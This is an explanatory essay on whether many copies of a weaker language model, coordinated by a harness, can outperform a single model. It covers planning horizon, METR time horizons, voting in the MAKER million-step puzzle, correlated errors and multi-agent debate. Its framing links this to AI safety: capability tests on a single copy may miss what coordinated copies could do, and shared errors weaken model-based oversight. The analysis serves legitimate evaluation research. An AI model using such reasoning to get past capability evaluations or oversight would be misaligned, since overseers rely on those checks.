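# Whether many copies of a weaker AI model, working together, make a more capable system

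## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a computer program that extends a text one short piece (a token) at a time. Developers now run dozens of copies of the same model on a single task, and in some projects as many as a thousand. One copy divides the task, others work on the parts, and ordinary software passes files and messages between them. Such a group might finish work that no single copy can, or it might only produce what one copy would have produced, with the same mistakes, faster and at several times the price.

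The question matters for AI risk because some arguments that a model is safe rest on tests in which a single copy was too weak to plan and carry out a long, harmful project. Those tests are a poor guide to what the model can do in use if a few hundred copies can manage such a project together, but a much better guide if the copies mostly repeat one another's errors.

### The parts of a team

Suppose a developer asks a language model to build a website that sells tickets for a small theatre. The model's *weights* are a set of numbers fixed by training. A computer that loads the weights and uses them to produce text is running an *instance* of the model, and many instances can run from the same weights at once. They differ in their *context*, the text an instance can read when it produces its next word. This includes its instructions, the files it has opened, and what it has written so far.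 The *context window* is the maximum size of that text. Text outside the context has no effect on the next word, even if the instance read it earlier and it was important then.

An instance becomes an *agent* when software runs it in a loop. The instance writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the context, and the instance writes the next command. The *harness* is all the ordinary software around the model, including the loop, the tools, the shared files and the tests.

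The agent reads the theatre's request and divides it into five parts: customer accounts, the seating plan, payment, ticket e-mails and a page for the staff. It starts five copies of itself and gives each one a part. The lead agent is called the *orchestrator*, the copies are its *subagents*, and the division of the work is a *decomposition*. All six agents form a *team*. A *verifier* is anything that judges whether a proposed answer is right, such as a test program that checks whether a customer can buy a seat. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports an experiment on web applications with lead agents and subagents. OpenAI and Anthropic both now build this arrangement into their products.

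The subagents have the same weights, so they have the same skills and gaps, but each has its own context. If the payment subagent stores prices in pence and the staff-page subagent assumes pounds, neither will find out unless the harness passes that information between them. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* treats this separation as both a benefit and a drawback. In its example, a customer-support agent looks up an order and gets back more than 2,000 tokens of order history, which then stay in its context while it tries to diagnose a technical fault. A subagent can do the lookup instead and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The drawback is that a discarded detail may later turn out to matter. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the orchestrator as an information bottleneck, because anything one subagent learns that is relevant to another's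 work has to pass through it, and critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

### Planning horizon and strategic coherence

*Planning horizon* means how long a chain of dependent steps a system can complete. Steps are dependent when they make sense only in light of earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right, and can never repair a wrong one, completes a chain of 69 steps only about half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly observed that the agents of its day seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

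METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, also devised the usual measure, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

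In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes the number as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50 percent success rate. People often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended, but the agent is usually much quicker than that. The estimates are also rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The estimates also depend on the kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

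METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people or many AI calls. The typical long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. So the work that is easiest to divide among a team does not count towards a longer horizon. A thousand agents that each fix one unrelated bug get a lot done, but their horizon is still that of one agent fixing one bug.

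A system has *strategic coherence* if its parts keep serving one plan as the plan changes. Suppose that halfway through the job, the theatre asks for customers to have ten minutes to pay for a seat they pick before it goes back on sale. The seating subagent has to add a timer, the payment subagent has to refuse late payments, and the e-mail subagent must not send a ticket for a seat whose hold has expired. The team is coherent if all three make the change and their versions agree. Otherwise, each part can pass its own tests while the theatre still sells the same seat twice.

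A system can have one of these abilities without the other. A harness that feeds agents one step at a time from a fixed recipe could reach the end of a very long chain without strategic coherence, because the plan never changes and no agent has to know it. A team could also stay perfectly coherent on a job that takes only an afternoon. Long projects in the ordinary sense need both abilities. METR's figures only partly cover strategic coherence, because its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others.

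### What the team has to beat

A claim that a team "outperforms a single agent" can rest on any of three comparisons, and whether it holds can depend on which one is used. Suppose a single agent produces a working ticket site in 30 percent of tries and costs 10 dollars a try, while a team of an orchestrator and five subagents succeeds in 60 percent of tries and costs 50 dollars a try.

The team easily beats one instance run once. This result is useful to anyone who wants to know what people could get out of a given model if they were willing to pay. But it doesn't show whether the teamwork helped, because the team also used five times as many tokens. Anthropic found that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, partly because each agent needs its own copy of the background and partly because agents use tokens for messages and summaries.

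An *equal-budget comparison* gives the single agent the same 50 dollars, which it could spend working for longer or building the site five times from scratch. If the five tries were independent and the developer's tests reliably picked out a working site, the single agent would produce one 83 percent of the time and beat the team. If the team wins at equal budget, that shows that dividing the work is itself useful. The budget may be measured in money, tokens or elapsed time. Five subagents working side by side for an hour use about five agent-hours, so a comparison at equal elapsed time still gives the team more computation. For this reason, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compares scores at both equal time and equal cost.

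The hardest test compares a team of weaker models with one stronger model. A *weaker model* here is one that, run once as a single instance, fails at the task or does worse on it than the stronger one. If copies of a model that builds the site 30 percent of the time could together match a model that manages 70 percent alone, organising the copies would have substituted for using a better model. It also matters who did the organising. If an engineer divided up the task, or a stronger model acted as orchestrator, the planning came from outside the weak copies, and the result shows that they can follow a good plan. The verifier raises the same issue, because a thorough test suite written by people already contains much of the knowledge of what a finished site has to do. Cost matters less in this comparison than in the others, because a win at a hundred times the cost would still be a serious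 finding for safety, even if it was a poor business proposition.

### Why copies might add up

The hope that many weak components can form a more capable system is older than language models. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably when each of its switching elements fails with some probability $\varepsilon$. Without error correction, if an element stores one bit and has a 1 percent chance of flipping it by mistake in each cycle, the probability that the bit is right after 100 cycles is about 57 percent, hardly better than a coin toss.

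His remedy was to run three copies of a network on the same input and pass on whatever answer at least two of them gave. If each copy errs with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, then two or more err together with probability $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$. The element that takes the vote can fail as well, so the error after voting is

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

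When this step is repeated, the outcome depends on whether $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth. If it is, and the copies start out right more often than wrong, the error settles at roughly $\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$, however long the computation runs. Elements that fail 8 percent of the time, for example, give a machine that is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or above, the output decays into noise. The error never drops below $\varepsilon$ in this design, because a single element has to deliver the final answer. A team whose orchestrator writes the final version has a similar weak point. Von Neumann got round this limit by replacing every wire with a bundle of wires and reading the message from the state of the whole bundle. With elements that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 times in 100, and a bundle of 10,000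 only two or three times in ten billion.

Voting can extend the planning horizon by keeping a chain of steps from becoming less reliable as it gets longer. Von Neumann explicitly stated two conditions for this to work. The copies must be trying to produce the same answer, and their errors must be independent. The theatre's subagents fail the first condition because each builds something different, which leaves nothing to vote on. If each part comes out right 90 percent of the time and the site needs all five, the site works 59 percent of the time. Dividing work creates more chances for failure unless something checks and repairs the parts before they are combined.

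In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intellect far beyond ours could take, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. Under the definition that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book, the whole must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The question for teams of today's models is more modest. It is how far adding models or organising them better can make up for a lack of quality in each one. Bostrom thought that each form is directly good at different tasks, the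 collective one at tasks that break into parallel parts, and that any of them could eventually lead to the others.

### Why they might not

The guide to Bostrom's chapter also gives a reason for doubt, suggesting that a single mind of comparable speed could do anything a collective can, at least as well and without the overhead of communication. It makes an exception for groups whose members bring different knowledge and approaches. Copies of one model have little of that variety because they share the same weights, although different prompts and some randomness make their outputs diverge.

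The worry is therefore *correlated errors*, mistakes that different instances make on the same items more often than independence would predict. Suppose each copy errs on 10 percent of questions. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three copies, counted without error, is wrong on 2.8 percent. If half of each copy's errors come from a blind spot that all the copies share, the majority is wrong on about 5.8 percent, and no number of further copies can bring that below 5. Von Neumann warned of this danger in his own machines, where errors might be amplified and perpetuated instead of cancelling out if a signal could travel back to the element it came from. He put random rewirings between the stages to break up the correlation. Shuffling messages among instances can keep one instance's mistake from coming straight back to it, but it can't remove a blind spot in the weights, because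 every instance has it.

Communication adds losses of its own. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compare teams of agents with networks of computers, where engineers have met the same troubles for decades: workers overwrite each other's files, act on stale information or wait for the slowest member. Agents bring a further one, since they tend to be agreeable and may talk each other into a wrong conclusion. Even a team with none of these faults runs into Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction $p$ of a job can run in parallel and $s$ workers share it, the job goes faster by a factor of at most

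$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

When half of a job has to happen in sequence, five workers can do it 1.67 times as fast as one worker, and adding more workers can never more than double the speed.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the formula on teams of one to five copies of the same model. They gave each team twenty small programming tasks, assigned to members in advance, and varied how many of the tasks depended on one another. When eighteen of the twenty were independent, teams typically finished about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, below the theoretical limit. When sixteen depended on one another, extra agents brought almost no gain. The study measured speed on work that a single agent also completed, so the result bears on a team's cost and completion time. Testing whether a team can complete a chain of dependent tasks that none of its members can complete alone would require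 tasks on which a single agent fails.

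## A million-step puzzle solved by voting on every step

In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used copies of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve a 1,048,575-move puzzle without a wrong move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called MAKER. It applies von Neumann's remedy of running several copies and taking a vote to every step of a long chain.

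The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, stands on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and twenty need over a million. In earlier tests that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks when one instance had to write out all the moves. With more disks, their success rate fell to zero.

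### Why one instance fails

Suppose an instance gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes $s$ steps with probability $p^s$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length of chain $H$ that the instance completes with a given probability $q$:

$$H = \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}.$$

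An instance that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 693 steps without a mistake. At 99.99 percent, it has an even chance of completing 6,931, so a gain in accuracy that would hardly show on a test of separate questions makes the chain ten times as long. But twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, which is still far too many at either accuracy. At 99.9 percent, the chance of getting them all right is a decimal with 455 zeros after the point. To have an even chance, an instance could make only one mistake in about 1.5 million steps on average.

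The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that similar arithmetic lies behind METR's time horizons. In his model, an agent runs a fixed risk of failure in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need, so its 50 percent time horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Ord reasoned that a long task is a series of subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model predicts an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, and a 99 percent horizon about a seventieth as long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a steeper drop, with measured 80 percent horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50 percent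 ones.

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that lets the risk rise or fall, and in the best fit it fell for every AI model. If that is right, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Ord added that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99 percent reliability, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give lengths that differ by a factor of 20.

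Even the falling risk is in doubt. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve when the risk within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a constant risk within each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. Its overall success rate drops by 28 percent between the shortest tasks and ten-minute ones, but only by about 7 percent between tasks of 100 and 110 minutes, because by then nearly all its successes are on the easier tasks.

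Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because an agent that succeeds on an easy task will tend to succeed on it again. Zhao applied this idea to METR's runs and found no model with a clearly falling risk. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the estimates were evidence against a constant or falling risk. This conclusion rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and in the newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. So METR's data do not show whether an agent becomes more or less reliable as it works.

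Sinha and colleagues tested this directly on a much simpler job. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and the knowledge, so the model only had to execute the plan. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

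The models also became less accurate as they went on, partly because the context grew longer. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history in which they controlled the share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models handled long contexts better but still had this weakness. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show it, and the other models improved when the harness removed old turns from the context.

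### One move, several votes and a filter

MAKER removes old turns entirely by using a new instance for every move. Each instance receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replies with one move and the resulting position. The harness then puts that position into the prompt for the next instance. (Meyerson and colleagues call these instances agents, but each gives a single reply and uses no tools.) No prompt contains a history of mistakes, and the error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the researchers added disks.

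The short steps make it possible to vote on each one. The harness collects replies to the same prompt until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. To estimate how often the right answer wins, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with one another. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and this second sequence is $((1-p)/p)^k$ times as likely as the first. These are therefore the odds that a vote goes wrong, and the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

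$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $k = 1$, the system accepts the first reply, and the formula reduces to $p^s$. For the twenty-disk puzzle and $p = 0.999$, this gives a success probability with 455 zeros after the decimal point. If the system requires a lead of two votes, it gets about one step in a million wrong and solves the puzzle 35 percent of the time. With a lead of three, it gets about one step in a billion wrong and solves the puzzle 99.9 percent of the time. A thirty-disk puzzle takes about a thousand times as many moves, but a lead of four is enough to reach the same success rate.

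The required lead $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$. A step takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, where $p$ is the model's accuracy on a single step, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. Instances can vote on the same step at the same time, so the elapsed time grows only in proportion to $s$. The model's accuracy matters much more than the length of the task. For a 95 percent chance of solving twenty disks, a model that is right 90 percent of the time needs a lead of 8 and about 10 votes per step. At 60 percent accuracy, it needs a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per step. If it is right less than half the time and its wrong replies agree, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

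Longer steps would greatly increase the compute needed for voting. If each instance made $m$ moves in one reply, its vote would count for the right answer only if all $m$ moves were right, which happens with probability $p^m$. Most wrong replies would differ from one another, so their votes would not accumulate for any one answer. Meyerson and colleagues count only the right reply and the most likely wrong one as usable votes, and the harness then needs on average $1/p^{m-1}$ replies to get a usable one. Each reply takes $m$ times as much compute, but there are only $1/m$ as many decisions, so these effects cancel. The factor $1/p^{m-1}$ remains, and it grows exponentially with $m$. At $p = 0.999$, voting takes about 2.7 times as much compute with replies of 1,000 moves as with single moves, and about 22,000 times as much with replies of 10,000 moves.

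Voting also seems to need the clean context. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, take majority votes on the running total, using as many tokens as it would have used for written reasoning. Voting improved its accuracy only slightly, much less than reasoning did. One likely explanation is that all the voters read the same history, including any mistakes in it, whereas MAKER's voters read only the current position.

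MAKER's third part is a filter that discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks for another. Long replies often signaled confusion. At step 539,011, for example, one instance treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It then counted three legal moves where there should have been one, and reasoned in circles until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones.

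Long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. The filter had a larger effect on *correlated errors*. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong, and would have expected one or two in the whole puzzle if errors were independent. They found many more when they kept long replies and used a program to repair faulty formatting. The count fell when they discarded suspect replies instead.

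### The million-step run

Before the full run, the researchers measured several models' error rates on randomly chosen steps. Small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones. The researchers estimated that gpt-4.1-mini would be the cheapest proprietary model for the whole job and would need a lead of three votes. Reasoning models priced higher per token than any they tested would have cost more even without mistakes, because the puzzle needs at least one reply for each of its million steps.

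They also checked whether two copies tended to fail on the same steps. In two separate runs of gpt-4.1-mini on a sample of 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times. We would expect this if the errors were independent, but the sample was too small to rule out rare shared errors. If the true rate of shared errors were 3 in 10,000 steps, a sample of this size would still contain none about 5 percent of the time, and the full puzzle would have about 300.

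The full run had a few difficult steps. Most were settled after three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round, as the theory predicts. But step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some instances moved disk 13 instead, because they mistook the bottom disk of another peg for the top one. They disagreed about the resulting position, so the harness split their votes between two answers, which made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest, and they warn that one such step can spoil a long task. Under the model of shared errors in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01 would leave about ten wrong moves in the puzzle, however many copies voted.

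### Executing a plan and finding one

Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that many agents solved a problem that a single-agent system cannot, and Cognizant also says that no single-agent model can achieve it. This is true only of a single instance that has to write out the moves without tools. An agent that can run code could solve the puzzle with a few lines. MAKER's instances also don't work together in the way the theatre's subagents do, since each one handles the whole current position and none sends messages to the others. One agent could do the same work by clearing its context before every reply and answering each step several times, so the gain comes from the clean context, the votes and the filter.

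Single instances were also improving at this kind of work without any votes. Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy in a version of the running-total test where the model had to add up many numbers in a single reply. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. A run of a million dependent steps is still hundreds of times longer, and the formula for $H$ gives the accuracy a single instance would need to complete it.

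A more important limit is that people had done much of the work beforehand. They told every instance to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had been of a different disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Meyerson and colleagues note that models most often propose this strategy when they aren't given one, so the model could perhaps have supplied it. But people also decided what counted as a step, what information each instance received and how it should report the result.

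The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The next instance needs only the last move and a list of twenty numbers on three pegs. An instance taking over the theatre's ticket site would need to know much more, such as whether the prices are in pence and why an earlier attempt at the payment page failed. Each step of the puzzle also has one right answer under the strategy, so the harness can count votes by exact match. Two good designs for a payment page would almost never match, so this kind of vote would count them as different answers.

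Meyerson and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They agree that code can solve the puzzle, but say they were testing whether a system of language models can carry out a very large number of steps. They distinguish *insight* (coming up with ideas and plans) from *execution* (carrying them out), and they supplied the strategy to study execution alone. The running-total experiments support this choice, because models failed there even though they had been given the plan. MAKER is therefore good evidence that copies of a weak model can follow a fixed plan for far longer than one copy can. It does not show whether they can find a plan or keep to a common purpose when the plan changes. In the previous section's terms, MAKER greatly extends the planning horizon on one kind of task but does not test strategic coherence.

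In a small experiment in the same paper, the instances had to find the steps for multiplying large numbers themselves. Some instances proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers. Others voted on which proposal to use, choosing from a list because proposals rarely match word for word. The process repeated until the parts were small enough to solve directly. With enough votes, copies of gpt-4.1-mini solved every tested problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers, better than a single instance in both cases. This partly answers the objection, but multiplication has a standard decomposition that any model has seen many times in training, and the chains of steps were short.

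Later work has not gone much further. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that MAKER requires the right steps to be known in advance and relies on brute-force sampling for its reliability. In their own system, 4,096 small agents sit on a square grid and pass uncertain cases to a larger model. The agents near the centre start first, and the others join in as those succeed. Kar and Kumar report that, in preliminary tests, a related way of choosing samples needed 40 to 70 percent fewer of them without losing accuracy. But they too tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi, and they assigned each move of the solution to a place on the grid beforehand. A grid of that size has room for the moves of at most twelve disks.

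*LEAD* (2026) compares making one move per call with letting each instance make as many moves as it can before a new one takes over. It adds a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, but again gives the models the optimal strategy in the prompt. In both later studies, as in the million-step run, the models received a solution method and had to carry it out.

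## Votes and debates among copies of one model

In the million-step puzzle, each vote settled a single move that almost every copy got right. Developers more often use votes to choose whole answers. The harness puts the same question to many copies of a model and returns the most common reply, a method that researchers call *self-consistency*. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's Gemini Ultra, which achieved a record score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with 32 replies per question. But voting can make results worse on questions that a single copy usually gets wrong, and a group has to succeed on those questions to be more capable than its members.

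### The jury theorem

The usual argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a jury has an odd number $n$ of members who choose between two verdicts. Each picks the right one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

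With three jurors, this is the same as von Neumann's two-out-of-three vote. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below it. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 75 percent of the time with 11 jurors and about 98 percent with 101.

Copies of one model meet the independence condition on any single question, because each copy samples its words at random without seeing the other replies. They don't meet it across a whole test, because some questions are harder for the model than others, and every copy has the same chance of answering a given question correctly. That chance may be 90 percent on one question and 30 percent on the next, so one copy's mistake is a sign that the question is hard and that the other copies are probably wrong too. A vote among enough copies returns the answer that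 the model gives most often, whether or not it is right.

### What a hundred votes are worth

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to repeated answers from language models. Score each of $n$ votes as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance $p(1-p)$, and if any two votes have correlation $r$, each pair has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. The share of right votes then has variance

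$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)\Big] = p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

With $m$ independent votes, the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If votes have a correlation of $r = 0.3$, a hundred of them are equivalent to 3.3 independent votes, and ten are equivalent to 2.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows, for panels of models that judge other models' answers, that adding voters can never raise the effective number of independent votes above $1/r$.

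Even this number can flatter a vote. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on four fifths of the questions in a test. On the remaining fifth, it is right 30 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. One copy scores 78 percent overall. The jury formula, applied to each group of questions separately, gives these results:

| Votes | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Whole test |
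|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 82.3% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 1.7% | 80.3% |
| unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The correlation between two copies on this test is 0.34. By a formula for how much the share of right votes varies, an unlimited number of votes is therefore equivalent to about three independent ones. But three independent voters who were each right 78 percent of the time would reach 87.6 percent accuracy by majority vote, and the copies never do. The formula doesn't account for the fifth of the questions on which most copies answer wrongly.

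Each extra pair of votes helps on the easy questions and hurts on the hard ones. The gains run out first, because five votes already settle nearly all the easy questions correctly while the hard ones still have 16 points to lose. Chen and colleagues worked out where the peak lies. If a share $\alpha$ of the questions is easy, with accuracy $p_1$, and the rest are hard, with accuracy $p_2$, then the best number of votes in a case like this one is about

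$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\ln\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}},$$

which gives 4.9 here. They saw the same rise and fall with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, when it checked 500 factual claims and they varied the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 67 percent of the time, so a large vote got it right. On another, it gave the right verdict 34 percent of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56 percent of the time, so a large vote almost always got it wrong.

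If the model's mistakes on the hard fifth were instead spread over many answers, each less common than the right one, a large vote would get those questions right too, and the score would approach 100 percent. How much voting helps therefore depends on how often the copies make the same mistake.

### How often models share their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two different models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On the second, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Models from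 the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement is due to faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were exceptional, though, and the models more often agreed on answers that really were wrong. Some agreement beyond what random choice would produce is also to be expected, since some wrong options are tempting to anyone.

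In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at whether more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models often agree just because they are both right, so the researchers built a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by score and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both tests, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend. If the trend continues, better models will gain less from voting with one another.

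*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth when the models share mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. Independent voters with the same error rates as the panel would have reached about 94 percent. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

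People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the model answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. But the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, and to 2.0 on a separate test with fixed answers.

These results are for different models, and copies of one model have even more in common. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, mixed copies of three small models, made by Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. In every combination they tested, two copies of the same model gave the same answer more often than two different models did. (Their measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones.)

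### Letting the copies argue

A vote counts only the final answers, so a copy that has found the correct proof gets the same single vote as a copy that has guessed. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues proposed *multi-agent debate*, which also uses the copies' reasoning. Each copy first answers the question alone. It then reads the other copies' answers and reasoning and revises its own answer. After a set number of these rounds, the harness takes a majority vote. The original experiments used three copies and two rounds.

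Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the contribution of the discussion from that of the vote. They ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, with and without debate. The table shows average accuracy when every copy in a debate could read all the others:

| Model | One copy | Vote of five, no debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
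| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

With Qwen, voting's lead over two rounds of debate came entirely from one set of arithmetic problems. On the other six sets, both methods averaged about 73 percent. With Llama, voting stayed ahead even when the arithmetic set was excluded. So on average, discussion added nothing beyond the vote, and long discussions made results worse.

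Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. Imagine that a copy holds ten tokens, six marked with the right answer and four with wrong ones, and answers by drawing a token at random. It then reads five answers from copies with the same beliefs, and adds one token for each answer it reads. On average three of the five are right, so the copy now has nine right tokens out of fifteen, which is still 60 percent. In general, a copy with $a$ right tokens out of $A$ has belief $p = a/A$, and after reading $n$ answers its expected belief is

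$$\frac{a + np}{A + n} = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p.$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates may drift towards or away from the truth, but the average across debates doesn't change. The researchers found that the average accuracy of individual copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the mathematical model predicts.

The copies' answers also become more alike as they read one another's, so the final vote improves accuracy less. If five copies always ended in complete agreement and each was still right 72 percent of the time, their vote would also be right 72 percent of the time. Voting before the discussion would have made use of the differences between their answers.

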